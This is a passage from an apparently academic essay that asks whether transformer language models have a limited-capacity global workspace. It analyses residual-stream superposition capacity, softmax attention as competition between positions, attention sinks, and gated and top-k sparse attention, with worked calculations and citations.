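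He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, came closer to separating the effect of the channel from that of the competition. In their small language model, one module has information about who holds which object and another has information about where each person is. The model must combine the two to answer "Where is the football?" Four modules write messages, and a learned softmax mixes these into a single broadcast. The model answered 98 per cent of such questions correctly, and switching the workspace off lowered its accuracy by 69 to 78 percentage points.

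To check what the broadcast does, He and Wu replaced a message meaning, in effect, "Jeff has the football" with one from another input, where Bill had it. In 97 per cent of cases, the receiving module then looked up Bill's location in its own memory and gave that as the answer, so it was using the broadcast rather than just passing on a finished answer.

He and Wu also trained versions in which every message always had the same weight, so that no message could displace another. The modules still used the broadcast in the same way, even in a version where they sent messages directly to each other without a common workspace. For this task, then, the modules needed a channel, but not competition or a common workspace. However, only two of the four modules had any facts to contribute, so the task placed little demand on the channel and there was little to choose between.

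Two more of their results give reason for caution about experiments that simply switch a workspace off. With the workspace off, the main models got 21 to 27 per cent of the combined questions right, although the answering module's own memory contained enough information for 46 to 53 per cent. Damaging a trained system can therefore exaggerate how much it needs the missing part. The same caution applies to Phua's agents with two slots. A different model had a workspace with competition built in, but one of its modules could read all the facts. Switching off the broadcast left 2,017 of 2,048 answers correct, so the model had learned to do almost everything without the workspace.

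Competition does seem to help when the modules' contributions differ in quality. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), including both Blums, built a working version of the Conscious Turing Machine in *CTM-AI*. Its processors are language models and other tools that rate their own messages, and a softmax over the ratings replaces the tournament. On a test of detecting sarcasm from words, voice and video, the full system scored 72.2 out of 100. Choosing the winner at random lowered the score to 66.8, and always choosing the message with the lowest rating lowered it to 62.9. Removing the broadcast lowered the full system's score by 3.5 points.

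Choosing the winning message at random keeps the workspace just as small but removes competition, because a stronger message no longer has a better chance of winning. The experiment is therefore evidence that competition is useful once space is scarce, but not that space should be scarce, because one message won in every version. Part of the loss has a simpler explanation. The system gives the winning message as its answer if the message's rating is high enough, so a badly chosen winner can be a wrong answer even if no other processor reads it.

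The best evidence for the limit itself comes from Goyal and colleagues, who trained networks with different numbers of slots to predict the paths of bouncing balls. They scored how cleanly each network divided the balls among its specialists, with 1 being perfect.

| Slots in the workspace | Separation of the balls | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| No workspace | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.135 |
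| 4 | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.351 | 0.080 |

The network did worse with two slots than with no workspace, and hardly better with ten. If a shared channel were all that mattered, ten slots should have worked at least as well as five. Goyal and colleagues take this as support for a limited-capacity channel. However, this is only one task, and the scenes in this dataset contain three to eight balls, so the best number of slots may depend on how many objects the network has to track.

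## How many contents the residual stream can hold at once

Goyal and colleagues chose how many slots their workspace had. Designers of an ordinary transformer don't set a number of slots, but they do set the width of the residual stream, which has to hold everything that passes from one layer to the next at a given position. This makes the stream the most obvious candidate for a stage of limited capacity. However, its capacity is not simply its number of dimensions, because models do not give each content its own dimension.

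### Features that share dimensions

A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for one concept or property. Activation space is the set of all values the stream could take, so a stream of 4,096 numbers is one point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A model with a feature for kettles represents a kettle by adding an arrow in the kettle direction, and a longer arrow means a stronger presence. It represents several contents at once by adding their arrows together. A later neuron or attention head can detect the kettle by taking the dot product of the stream with the kettle direction, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and summing the products. The total is the length of the kettle arrow, increased by other arrows that point partly the same way and reduced by those that point partly the opposite way.

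When two features have directions at right angles, neither affects the dot product used to read the other. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions that are all at right angles, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Superposition uses these extra directions to store more features than there are dimensions. This causes interference, because each active feature slightly disturbs the readouts of the others.

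Researchers had long suspected that neural networks do this. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in networks small enough to draw. Each network received a list *x* of feature values. Every value was zero with some fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze this list into a shorter list *h* and then reconstruct it:

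*h* = *Wx*

reconstruction = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each column of the matrix *W* is the direction the network learned for one feature. Multiplying *h* by the transpose *W*ᵀ takes the dot product of *h* with every direction at once. The ReLU function sets negative results to zero, and the learned offset *b* can also remove small positive errors. Training penalised reconstruction errors more heavily for features that the researchers had marked as important.

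With five features and two dimensions, the network stored more features when they were sparser. When the features were active all the time, it stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Sparsity makes such a difference because two features interfere with each other only when both are active. If each is active 10 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both are active only 1 per cent of the time. The benefit of storing an additional feature is then large compared with the interference it causes. Without the ReLU, the same networks never stored more features than they had dimensions, because nothing filtered out the small errors.

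The neat shapes may occur only in these tiny networks, but the trade-off between benefit and interference is more general. Tom Henighan and Chris Olah later reported in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that the shapes depend on the number of features per dimension and the length of training.

### How many features can be active together

A model can have many more features than its residual stream holds at one moment, just as a person who knows 30,000 words can say only one at a time. The limit in global workspace theory applies to contents that are present together, and a short calculation gives a rough estimate of that limit for the residual stream.

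Suppose that a model has *N* features with random directions in a stream of *d* dimensions, that every active feature has strength 1, and that a readout is a single dot product. The dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. If we rotate the space so that one vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's *d* coordinates add up to 1. Its direction is random, so the squares all have the same average, 1/*d*. The cosine is therefore typically about 1/√*d* in size, and it is negative as often as positive. For *d* = 4,096, this size is 1/64, or about 0.016.

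If *k* other features are active, a readout picks up *k* of these overlaps. They partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of *k*:

noise in one readout ≈ √(*k*/*d*)

With 25 other features active, the noise is 5/64, or about 0.08, which is small compared with a signal of 1. With 400 active, it is 20/64, or about 0.31.

How much noise is too much depends on what the readout is for. Let a feature count as present when its readout exceeds a threshold *t*. The noise closely follows a bell curve, so the chance that it lifts an absent feature above the threshold is at most *e* to the power of −*t*²*d*/(2*k*). This chance may be tiny for any one feature, but a large repertoire contains a great many absent features. The expected number of false alarms stays below one as long as

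*k* ≤ *d t*² / (2 ln *N*)

With *d* = 4,096, *t* = 0.5 and *N* = one million, the limit is 1,024 divided by 27.6, or about 37. The formula slightly underestimates the limit, which is about 45 using the exact bell curve, so roughly 40 features can be active before false alarms become common. The next table uses the exact curve.

| Active features | Noise in one readout | Expected false alarms among a million features |
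|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 | 0.0001 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 700 |
| 400 | 0.31 | 55,000 |

False alarms rise steeply even though the noise rises gently. Missed features are much rarer than false alarms because, with 100 active features, there are only 100 to miss and almost a million absent ones that could look present. The chance that even one active feature falls below the threshold is about 7 per cent.

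The size of the repertoire has little effect on the limit, because the formula contains only its logarithm. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, cite research that identified about twelve million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and suggested that the full number was probably far larger. Twelve million features would lower the limit from 37 to 31, and a billion would lower it to 25. The stream's capacity also depends on how it is used, since a component that only has to distinguish 100 candidates, such as the names of countries, could tolerate about 111 active features in the same stream.

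### How realistic the assumptions are

Training could in principle find better directions than random ones, but there is little room for improvement. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a known result about the largest overlap among a set of unit vectors. If *ν* vectors share *m* dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

√((*ν* − *m*) / (*m*(*ν* − 1)))

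This approaches 1/√*m*, the typical overlap of random directions, when the vectors far outnumber the dimensions. Training can change which features overlap. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks tended to put features that occur together at right angles, and features that never occur together in opposite directions. This makes familiar combinations easier to read than the calculation suggests, and some unfamiliar ones harder.

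Unequal strengths can make crowding worse. The noise depends on the squares of the strengths, so one feature of strength 5 disturbs the others as much as 25 features of strength 1.

Assuming a linear readout may underestimate how many features can fit, because a decoder that worked out all the active features jointly, as in compressed sensing, could cope with more crowding. But a single neuron begins with a dot product, so it cannot do this in one step. Some features may also need several dimensions each, and fewer of those would probably fit. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread argues that multidimensional features would change little for most research on model internals, provided that features still combine linearly.

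Liu and colleagues also compared this geometry with real models, treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its unembedding vector as the feature's direction. In four families of open models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the average squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/*d*, as it would for random directions. In their toy networks with strong superposition, the reconstruction error was roughly proportional to the number of active features and inversely proportional to the width, which is also what squaring √(*k*/*d*) gives.

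The prediction error of whole language models shows a similar pattern. After subtracting the part that does not depend on model size, the error was roughly inversely proportional to the width raised to the power 0.91, where the theory predicts 1. This is weaker evidence, because wider models usually have more layers too and at least one other theory predicts the same relationship for a different reason. The overlaps are more direct evidence, although tokens are only the most visible of a model's features.

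A design called hyper-connections widens the stream by keeping several parallel copies of it at each position, with learned weights for mixing them. Four copies of a 4,096-dimensional stream have 16,384 dimensions, which would raise the limit from 37 to about 148. But each layer still reads a mixture only as wide as an ordinary stream, so a single layer may not benefit from all the extra capacity.

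### Storing features and computing with them

A model has to keep its features legible and also compute new ones from them. If "kettle" and "hot" are both active, it may need to compute a feature for the danger of burns and write that to the stream as well. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* using the logical operation AND, whose output is on only when both inputs are on.

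The simplest network for detecting which pairs of features are active together has one neuron for every pair, so 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons. Hänni and colleagues found a way to use far fewer. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and fires if at least two of them are active. To check a particular pair, the network averages the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets include both features. If both are active, all these neurons fire. Otherwise, only the few whose subsets happen to include enough other active features fire, and the average stays small.

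A network of width *d* can repeat such steps to imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about *d* to the power of 1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. For *d* = 4,096, that is about 262,000. A deep network also needs error-correcting layers, because the noise from one step would otherwise cause errors in the next.

Adler and Shavit proved that, for a broad class of such tasks, *n* neurons can compute at most on the order of *n*²/log *n* features. The proof is a counting argument. A network needs a different parameter setting for each of the vast number of tasks it could learn, but *n* neurons connected to *n* inputs have only about *n*² parameters of limited precision. Storing features without computing them takes far fewer neurons, since the number of features that *n* neurons can represent grows exponentially with *n*.

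These figures count all the available features, and the constructions work only if few of them are active at a time. Adler and Shavit can adapt their network to *v* active inputs, but this multiplies the resources it needs by about *v* × 2^*v*, ignoring a logarithmic factor. The multiplier is 8 for two active features, 10,240 for ten and more than 800 million for 25. In the AND network of Hänni and colleagues, the bound on the error grows with the square of the number of active features, whereas noise in a plain readout grows only with the square root of that number.

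These resource requirements suggest that the residual stream can keep more contents readable than a layer can combine in every possible way. This matters for the comparison with a workspace, whose contents, according to the theory, should be available for new combinations as well as for separate readouts. The requirements don't prove that a transformer can combine only a few features, since someone may find a more efficient design.

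### Would clean neurons change the calculation?

Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, and Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition as an explanation. Researchers have since questioned how mixed neurons are. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders, which researchers developed to separate superposed features. Nick Cammarata raised the same question in October 2026, as did researchers at Anthropic the following month.

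The residual stream would still have superposition if every neuron stood for exactly one concept. A model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 typically has 16,384 neurons per layer, or 524,288 in total, and each neuron adds its own vector to the stream. More than half a million concepts would therefore have to share 4,096 dimensions. The interference calculation depends on how many directions the model uses and how many are active together.

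### Whether the stream is a bottleneck

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) judge whether a workspace is a bottleneck by comparing its capacity with that of the modules that feed it. Whether the residual stream is a bottleneck by this standard depends on which components count as modules.

In a model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, a layer might have 32 attention heads that each work with 128 dimensions. Together the heads produce 4,096 numbers, which matches the width of the stream, so by this measure there is no bottleneck between the heads and the stream.

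The stream can be seen as a bottleneck because all the layers write to it. The attention heads in 32 layers produce 131,072 numbers, and half a million neurons add their own contributions. The layers run one after another, but they share the same space because what each one writes stays in the stream until something cancels it. The stream is extremely narrow compared with this combined output.

The second count is fairer, because the stream does have to carry the work of earlier layers past later ones. But it counts all the components that could write to the stream, while whether room is scarce depends on how many contents they actually produce at once. Adler and Shavit describe sparse activity as an observed fact about large models. If the components produce only 30 features at a given token, a stream with room for 37 can hold them all, even if the model can represent millions. The roughly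 25 reportable concepts that Gurnee and colleagues counted in Claude don't show whether room is scarce, since they are only part of what the stream carries.

A forum post, *toy transformers may represent belief state geometry*, describes a small transformer that clearly had more capacity than it needed. Its residual stream retained information that had provably become useless for prediction. The model dropped this information, oldest first, only when its capacity was limited enough. If large models behave similarly, finding information in the stream doesn't show that it was selected over other information. The experiment also shows that a tight limit can make a network more selective, but here the experimenter had to impose that limit.

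Capacity may be scarcer in small parts of the stream. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that attention heads compress information into subspaces, or groups of directions, which all later layers can read. In GPT-2, one such subspace marks the positions of items in a list and has only three dimensions. The model has trouble copying the right item when many items crowd this space. This shortage affects one kind of information, and the rest of the stream may still have plenty of room.

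Global workspace theory also requires that a shortage of capacity lead to selection among contents. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) discusses the worry that transformers show no competition over a limited-capacity bottleneck. It presents the reportable representations that Gurnee and colleagues found as a partial answer; the width of the residual stream is a much weaker one.

### Crowding without a contest

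To test whether features compete for room in the residual stream, suppose that 25 features of strength 1 are active and one becomes five times as strong. The noise these features cause in the readout of another feature rises from 5/64 to 7/64, or from about 0.08 to 0.11. Overlaps are positive as often as negative, so about half of the other features look slightly stronger and half slightly weaker. Nearly all of them stay well above a threshold of 0.5, so the stronger feature has not pushed anything out.

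When the residual stream holds many features at once, each is harder to read out, but none has to be removed. Dehaene and Naccache write that sparse concepts can share dimensions without interference. Some interference always remains, but with 25 features in 4,096 dimensions it makes little practical difference.

Features in opposite directions are an exception. Suppose a model stores "day" as +1 and "night" as −1 in the same dimension. If both are active at full strength, they cancel and neither can be read. If "day" has strength 1 and "night" has strength 0.4, their sum is 0.6, and a readout with a ReLU gives 0.6 for "day" and 0 for "night", so the weaker feature is lost and the stronger one is reduced.

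Features stored in opposite directions do compete, but only with each other. "Night" can displace "day" but not "kettle", whereas in a global workspace any content might displace any other. This competition should also be rare in familiar situations, because the toy networks tended to use opposite directions for features that never occur together.

Features also compete for space more broadly during training. In the toy networks, the least important features got no direction when space was tight. This competition determines what a model can ever represent, whereas the theory is about what gets in at a particular moment. The difference is like that between an adult who never learned to distinguish two foreign vowels and one who misses a gorilla while counting basketball passes.

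The residual stream's width therefore limits how many contents it can hold at once, and room becomes scarce under heavy load, but the contents don't generally compete with one another. The width limit also fails the overload test, in which the least relevant contents should drop out first. Noise from crowding depends on how many features are active, how strong they are and how their directions overlap, but not on which of them the current task needs. A model could learn to represent relevant features with longer vectors, which would survive the noise better, but then the components that set those lengths would be doing the selecting.

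State-dependent selection would occur even in a stream of unlimited width. Every head and neuron reads the stream before writing to it, so what the stream already holds influences what enters next. Layers can also cancel each other's contributions, and normalisation makes the effect of one content depend on the strength of the rest, but neither effect is a consequence of the stream's width.

The residual stream is a shared workspace only within one token position. By the estimate above, the 1,000 streams of a 1,000-token text could hold about 37,000 active features in total. In "Ana put the kettle on the", details about Ana can stay at "Ana", where later attention heads can retrieve them from the key-value cache, so they need not take up room at the last word. Each new token adds another stream, whereas a longer conversation does not enlarge a person's workspace.

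Even Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who accept workspaces of unlimited size, require contents to compete for entry. But a feature in the residual stream at the token "kettle" does not reduce the space available for a feature at the token "Ana".

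## Softmax attention as competition between positions

Positions such as "kettle" and "Ana" do compete for weight in any attention head that reads them both. Each head divides a fixed total weight among positions, so when one position gains weight, the others together lose the same amount. This is the most obvious form of competition in an ordinary transformer, and it follows directly from the attention formula.

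### How a head divides its weight

A head has a query *q* at the present position, and a key *k*ⱼ and a value *v*ⱼ at every position *j* that it can read. It combines them in three steps:

score of position *j*: *s*ⱼ = *q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*

weight of position *j*: *w*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / (sum of exp(*s*) over all positions)

output of the head = sum over all positions of *w*ⱼ × *v*ⱼ

Here *d* is the number of dimensions of the query and the keys, and exp(*s*) means *e* to the power of *s*. Dividing by √*d* stops the scores from growing just because the vectors have more dimensions. The second step is the softmax.

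Suppose an attention head at the last word of "Ana put the kettle on the" gives "kettle" a score of 2, "put" a score of 1 and "Ana" a score of 0. If we ignore the other words, softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the head's output is mostly the value from "kettle", with some from "put" and a little from "Ana".

If the score of "kettle" rises to 3, the weights become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. "Put" loses more than half its weight, even though its key matches the query as well as before. This is a soft form of the rivalry defined earlier. *DnA* (2026), a paper on attention in image models, calls it competitive normalisation under a fixed attention budget.

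The scale of the scores determines how evenly attention is spread across positions. Multiplying them by four gives 8, 4 and 0, and the weights become 0.98, 0.02 and almost nothing. Multiplying them by zero would give each position a weight of one third. A head can therefore learn anything from a plain average to nearly winner-take-all attention by producing shorter or longer queries and keys.

Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0, so a head whose query matches no position well still distributes a total weight of 1 across the positions.

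The competition here is also between positions, rather than between the features they hold. The residual stream at "kettle" may hold features for a household object, for heat and for a singular noun, but the head applies a single weight to the whole value from that position. A matrix fixed by training determines which of these features the value contains. Features at the same position therefore never compete for that head's weight, which scales all the features in the value equally.

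### Similar contests in the brain

In a winner-take-all circuit, neurons inhibit one another over repeated cycles until only one remains active. A softmax produces a similar result in a single step. The exponential exaggerates the differences between candidates, and dividing by the total makes each candidate reduce the weight of the others, as inhibition does. *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore treats softmax attention as a special case of divisive normalisation, in which each neuron's response is divided by the activity of a pool of neurons.

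Reynolds and Heeger (2009), in *The Normalization Model of Attention*, used divisive normalisation to explain how attention changes the activity of neurons in the visual cortex. Leaving out a threshold for firing, their model is

response = (attention × drive) / (suppression + σ)

The drive is how strongly a stimulus excites the neuron. Attention is a factor that is 1 by default and larger for attended places or features. The suppression pools attention × drive over many neurons, including some that prefer other stimuli, and σ is a constant.

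Suppose a neuron prefers upward motion, and an upward and a downward stimulus both appear in the part of the visual field it responds to. In a simplified version, each stimulus has a drive of 10, the suppression is the sum of the drives present, σ is 1 and attention doubles a drive. The neuron's response to the upward stimulus alone is 10/11, or 0.91. With both stimuli it is 10/21, or 0.48. Attending to the upward stimulus raises the response to 20/31, or 0.65, and attending to the downward one lowers it to 10/31, or 0.32. Attention reduces the unattended stimulus's contribution only by strengthening the other stimulus, which increases the shared denominator, just as a higher score for "kettle" reduces the weights of the other positions.

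Recordings from monkeys had seemed to support different theories of attention. In one experiment, attention raised responses a lot at intermediate contrast but little at high contrast, while in another it also raised them substantially at high contrast. Reynolds and Heeger reproduced both patterns with their normalisation model by changing the size of the stimulus and of the attended region. They adjusted the model by hand to resemble the recordings, so this is evidence that one mechanism could produce both results, but weaker evidence that it did. Normalisation can also produce winner-take-all responses. *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex* cites recordings from category-selective regions of the monkey brain, where a winner-take-all rule explained many responses that an average could not, as the model predicts.

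*Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) describes attention in machines and models of attention in neuroscience as very closely related, despite appearances. Their formulas do differ, however. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) points out that the brain's version raises each input to a power, whereas softmax uses an exponential. With a power of 2 and no added constant, inputs of 2 and 1 give responses in the ratio 4 to 1, and so do inputs of 4 and 2. With softmax, the same doubling raises the ratio from 2.7 to 1 to 7.4 to 1, so scaling up all the inputs also gives the strongest one a larger share.

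Standard softmax also lacks the constant σ, so its weights always sum to 1. With σ, the brain's version can respond weakly to everything. If both stimuli in the example were very faint, with drives of 0.1, the response to each would be 0.1/1.2, or about 0.08.

The resemblance makes attention a plausible mechanism for selection, but it doesn't make attention a workspace. Reynolds and Heeger explain recordings from the visual areas V4 and MT, which global workspace theory would count among the modules. In that theory, content that wins the competition in those areas must still compete for the workspace.

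### Large crowds of distractors

Softmax attention becomes less selective as a text gets longer. If one position scores 5 above each of its distractors, it receives exp(5), or about 148, times as much weight as each distractor.

| Distractors | Weight of the target |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 |

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the highest and lowest scores of a head differ by at most δ, no position among *n* can get more than exp(δ)/*n* of the weight. In a given transformer with a fixed vocabulary, this difference has an upper limit for each head, so every weight must shrink towards zero as the text gets longer. To keep the same weight against ten times as many distractors, the target's score lead over them would have to grow by about 2.3.

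How long a text must be before a head loses its sharpness depends on the head. Veličković and colleagues ran a file of about 4,000 tokens through two versions of Google's Gemma model and found that the difference between a head's highest and lowest scores averaged 5.7 in one and 5.8 in the other. If one position had the highest score and 4,000 others scored 5.7 lower, it would get only about 7 per cent of the attention. But the largest difference in the bigger model was 32.7, which would be enough to keep a head sharp over any text of realistic length.

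Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16 and report a property of it, then tested it on larger sets. Accuracy fell from 98.6 per cent with 16 items to 53.8 per cent with 1,024 and 12.4 per cent with 16,384. Making the softmax sharper whenever the weights were too spread out raised accuracy on the largest sets only to 14.0 per cent. The spreading of attention probably doesn't explain all of the decline, because the largest and second-largest items also lie closer together in a bigger set. Other researchers have connected this spreading with the limits of transformers on n-back tasks, in which each new item has to be compared with an earlier one.

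A system can still be a workspace if many weak items together usually beat a strong one. In the Conscious Turing Machine of Blum and Blum, a chunk's chance of winning is its share of the total intensity, so a chunk of intensity 148 among 10,000 chunks of intensity 1 would win 1.5 per cent of the time. When it did win, every processor would receive it whole, whereas an attention head delivers the target every time but at 1.5 per cent of its strength.

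Whether the target is still readable then depends on the distractors' values. If these are unrelated vectors of the same length as the target's, they mostly cancel out, and the 10,000 distractors together would add a vector of length 0.01, shorter than the target's 0.015. If they point in similar directions, they add up instead. For example, eight positions with a score of 0 and the same value together receive 52 per cent of the attention weight, against 48 per cent for a single position with a score of 2. This resembles the way modules in Baars's theory can help a content into the workspace by supporting it together.

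Attention can also become too concentrated. *SSA* (2025) describes how inputs of very large magnitude can create such wide gaps between scores that nearly all the weight goes to one token, whether or not it is relevant to the task.

### Weight on the first token

A head's attention weights must add up to one, even when there is nothing useful to copy. In that case, many heads put the weight on the first token of the text, which is often just a marker for the beginning. A token that gets a lot of weight but carries little information is called an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that the first token often gets the largest weight in 98 per cent of the heads in Llama and other widely used models.

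Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, examined a head in Gemma 7B that uses the first token as an attention sink. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head puts nearly all its weight on the apostrophe. Otherwise it puts its weight on the first token, whose value vector has a very small norm, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

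The sink also gives the competition something like a threshold. If the first token has a score of 6, candidates with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get less than 3 per cent of the weight combined. A candidate has to score higher than the sink to get more weight than it. The weights still vary smoothly with the scores, however, so this is not ignition.

Barbero and colleagues also counted the heads that give the first token at least 80 per cent of their attention weight on average. In Llama 3.1, these made up 46 per cent of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73 per cent in the 70-billion model and 78 per cent in the 405-billion model. Such a head may still become active at a particular word, as the apostrophe head does, but at any one position the competition matters in far fewer heads than the model contains.

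One explanation for attention sinks is that they keep repeated mixing from making the streams at different positions too similar. In one test, changing "greatest" to "best" in a prompt had effects that spread much further through Gemma's other positions when the beginning marker was missing. Small models trained on 128-token texts developed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts developed many. If this explanation is right, large transformers learn to limit how much information their positions share, whereas the purpose of a workspace is to share information.

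### Attention without a fixed total

Several designs drop the rule that attention weights must sum to one, which makes it possible to test whether competition between positions is useful.

The simplest is sigmoid attention, which converts each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores. Another keeps the softmax but adds a learned constant to the denominator for each head. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes models that use such a constant so that a head's weights can sum to nearly 0. The constant plays the same role as σ in the model of Reynolds and Heeger. The table gives the weights in per cent, with exp(4) as the constant.

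| Scores | Softmax | Softmax with a constant | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 67, 24, 9 | 11, 4, 2 | 88, 73, 50 |
| 3, 1, 0 | 84, 11, 4 | 26, 3, 1 | 95, 73, 50 |
| 6, 5, 4 | 67, 24, 9 | 61, 22, 8 | 100, 99, 98 |

Raising the first score from 2 to 3 greatly reduces the other positions' weights under the ordinary softmax, slightly reduces them when the denominator includes an added constant, and leaves them unchanged under the sigmoid, because positions do not compete in sigmoid attention.

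Sigmoid attention works about as well as softmax attention, at least in fairly small models. In *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (2024), speech recognition systems had similar error rates with sigmoid and softmax attention, for example 2.3 and 2.2 per cent on one set of clean recordings. *Sigmoid Self-Attention has Lower Sample Complexity than Softmax Self-Attention* (2025) reports that a billion-parameter language model with sigmoid attention did as well as or better than its softmax counterpart on most tests of reasoning and general knowledge, and ran faster. The model read at most 2,048 tokens at a time, so the comparison doesn't cover the long texts where selection should matter most.

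Gated attention has been tested in larger models. It keeps the softmax but multiplies each head's output by factors between 0 and 1, so a head's output can be reduced to almost nothing without a sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 30 variants in models with up to 15 billion parameters. Gating reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent. In the 15-billion-parameter model, it lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 6.03 to 5.76 and raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.8 to 60.8. Gated models also gained more than 10 points on a test with texts longer than their training texts. According to *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026), production models such as Qwen3-Next have since adopted the method, and the average gate value is about 0.12.

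A gate scales the result of attention without changing how positions compete. The scaling depends on the residual stream at the current position, not on which position won the competition. Gates worked somewhat better when each head had its own than when all the heads in a layer shared one, although Qiu and colleagues found only small differences. If the model benefited from a single common decision about what to let in, the shared gate should have worked better.

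Models without competition between positions have kept up with models that have it, which suggests that attention does not depend on competition. This fits He and Wu's finding that modules needed a channel but no competition. The evidence against needing a fixed total of attention is stronger than the evidence against needing competition, because large models that relax the total, such as DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3-Next, still use a softmax to divide attention among positions.

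### Selection with a hard limit

Other designs make the competition stricter. In top-*k* sparse attention, only the *k* highest-scoring positions receive any weight. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes this method, which DeepSeek used to save computing time on long texts.

Before the attention heads of a layer do anything, a small component called the lightning indexer scores every earlier position:

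index score of a position = sum over indexer heads of *w* × ReLU(*q* · *k*)

The weights *w* and the queries *q* come from the stream at the current token, and *k* comes from the earlier position. The layer keeps the 2,048 positions with the highest index scores, and its heads then apply ordinary softmax attention to only these. In a text of 128,000 tokens, this leaves out more than 98 per cent of the positions.

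DeepSeek first trained the indexer to predict the total weight each position received from all the heads in the layer, and then trained the whole model with the selection in place. The resulting model performed about as well as the previous version with full attention, on both short and long texts, so leaving out most of the text at each step apparently did little harm. Selection also limits the crowding problem. If the indexer selects a target with a lead of 5, the target gets 7 per cent of the weight against 2,047 distractors, compared with only 1.5 per cent against 10,000.

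Top-*k* attention comes closer to a workspace entrance than any other form of attention discussed here. Once the text is longer than 2,048 tokens, not every position can enter, and each one that moves into the top 2,048 pushes another out. All the heads of the layer share the same list of selected positions, so they all lose access to whatever it leaves out.

However, each layer with this design makes its own list by independently scoring all the earlier tokens again (*IndexCache*, 2026). *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026), which notes that the GLM-5 models use the same mechanism, reports that adjacent layers select strongly overlapping sets, so a layer can reuse an earlier layer's list.

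DeepSeek has since built some of this sharing into its models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a design in which some layers reuse an earlier layer's list of 512 entries. In the upper half of the network, one layer also picks a pool of candidates, for example 16,384 positions, and later layers can choose only from that pool. An early selection thus restricts what many later layers can retrieve from distant text. But every layer also reads a window of the most recent tokens, which are included without competing for a place.

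A selection shared by the entire network would come much closer to a common stage. Other researchers have tried using one selection in all layers, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* cites the resulting limits on performance as a reason to let the lists differ between layers. Layers seem to benefit from retrieving different things. In the earlier DeepSeek-V4-Flash, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), 21 layers pick 512 entries and 20 read the whole distant text in heavily compressed form. Text that the first group leaves out can still reach the network through the second, in less detail.

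### A thousand contests at every word

The smallest Llama 3.1 model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so it computes 1,024 separate attention softmaxes at every position, or about a million over a text of 1,000 tokens.

The best reason to see attention as the theory's selection mechanism is that it meets the condition of state-dependent selection. A head computes its query from the residual stream at the current position, which contains what earlier layers have brought in. Once a head in layer 10 has copied information from "kettle" to the last word, a head in layer 20 can use it to form a query for things that kettles stand on. Without that information, the layer 20 head might select something else from the same earlier positions.

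The softmax formula can also be used in a real workspace. Goyal and colleagues used it to decide which specialists could write to a few shared slots. The arrangement around the formula made their system a workspace, because the specialists could exchange information only through those slots. In an ordinary transformer, each head has its own competition and its own output.

That difference undermines the comparison. Suppose one head gives "kettle" 90 per cent of its weight and "Ana" 10, while another head in the same layer does the opposite. Both heads add their outputs to the same stream, which ends up with about as much from "Ana" as from "kettle". The two positions compete strongly within each head, but neither loses overall in the layer.

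Losing the competition also has few consequences, because the keys and values of "Ana" stay in the key-value cache, where another head can retrieve them in the next layer or at the next word. In an attentional blink, by contrast, a person who misses the second target usually can't retrieve it later.

Contents don't generally compete for room in the residual stream, so a position that receives little attention weight in one head can still contribute through another. This counts against a possible reply that the residual stream is the common stage and the heads only control what enters it.

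The positions that win the competition also pass information directly to only one position, and heads at the next token must retrieve anything they need through a separate competition. Some heads relay content that the model can report, but they relay it from one position to another rather than broadcasting it to the whole system.

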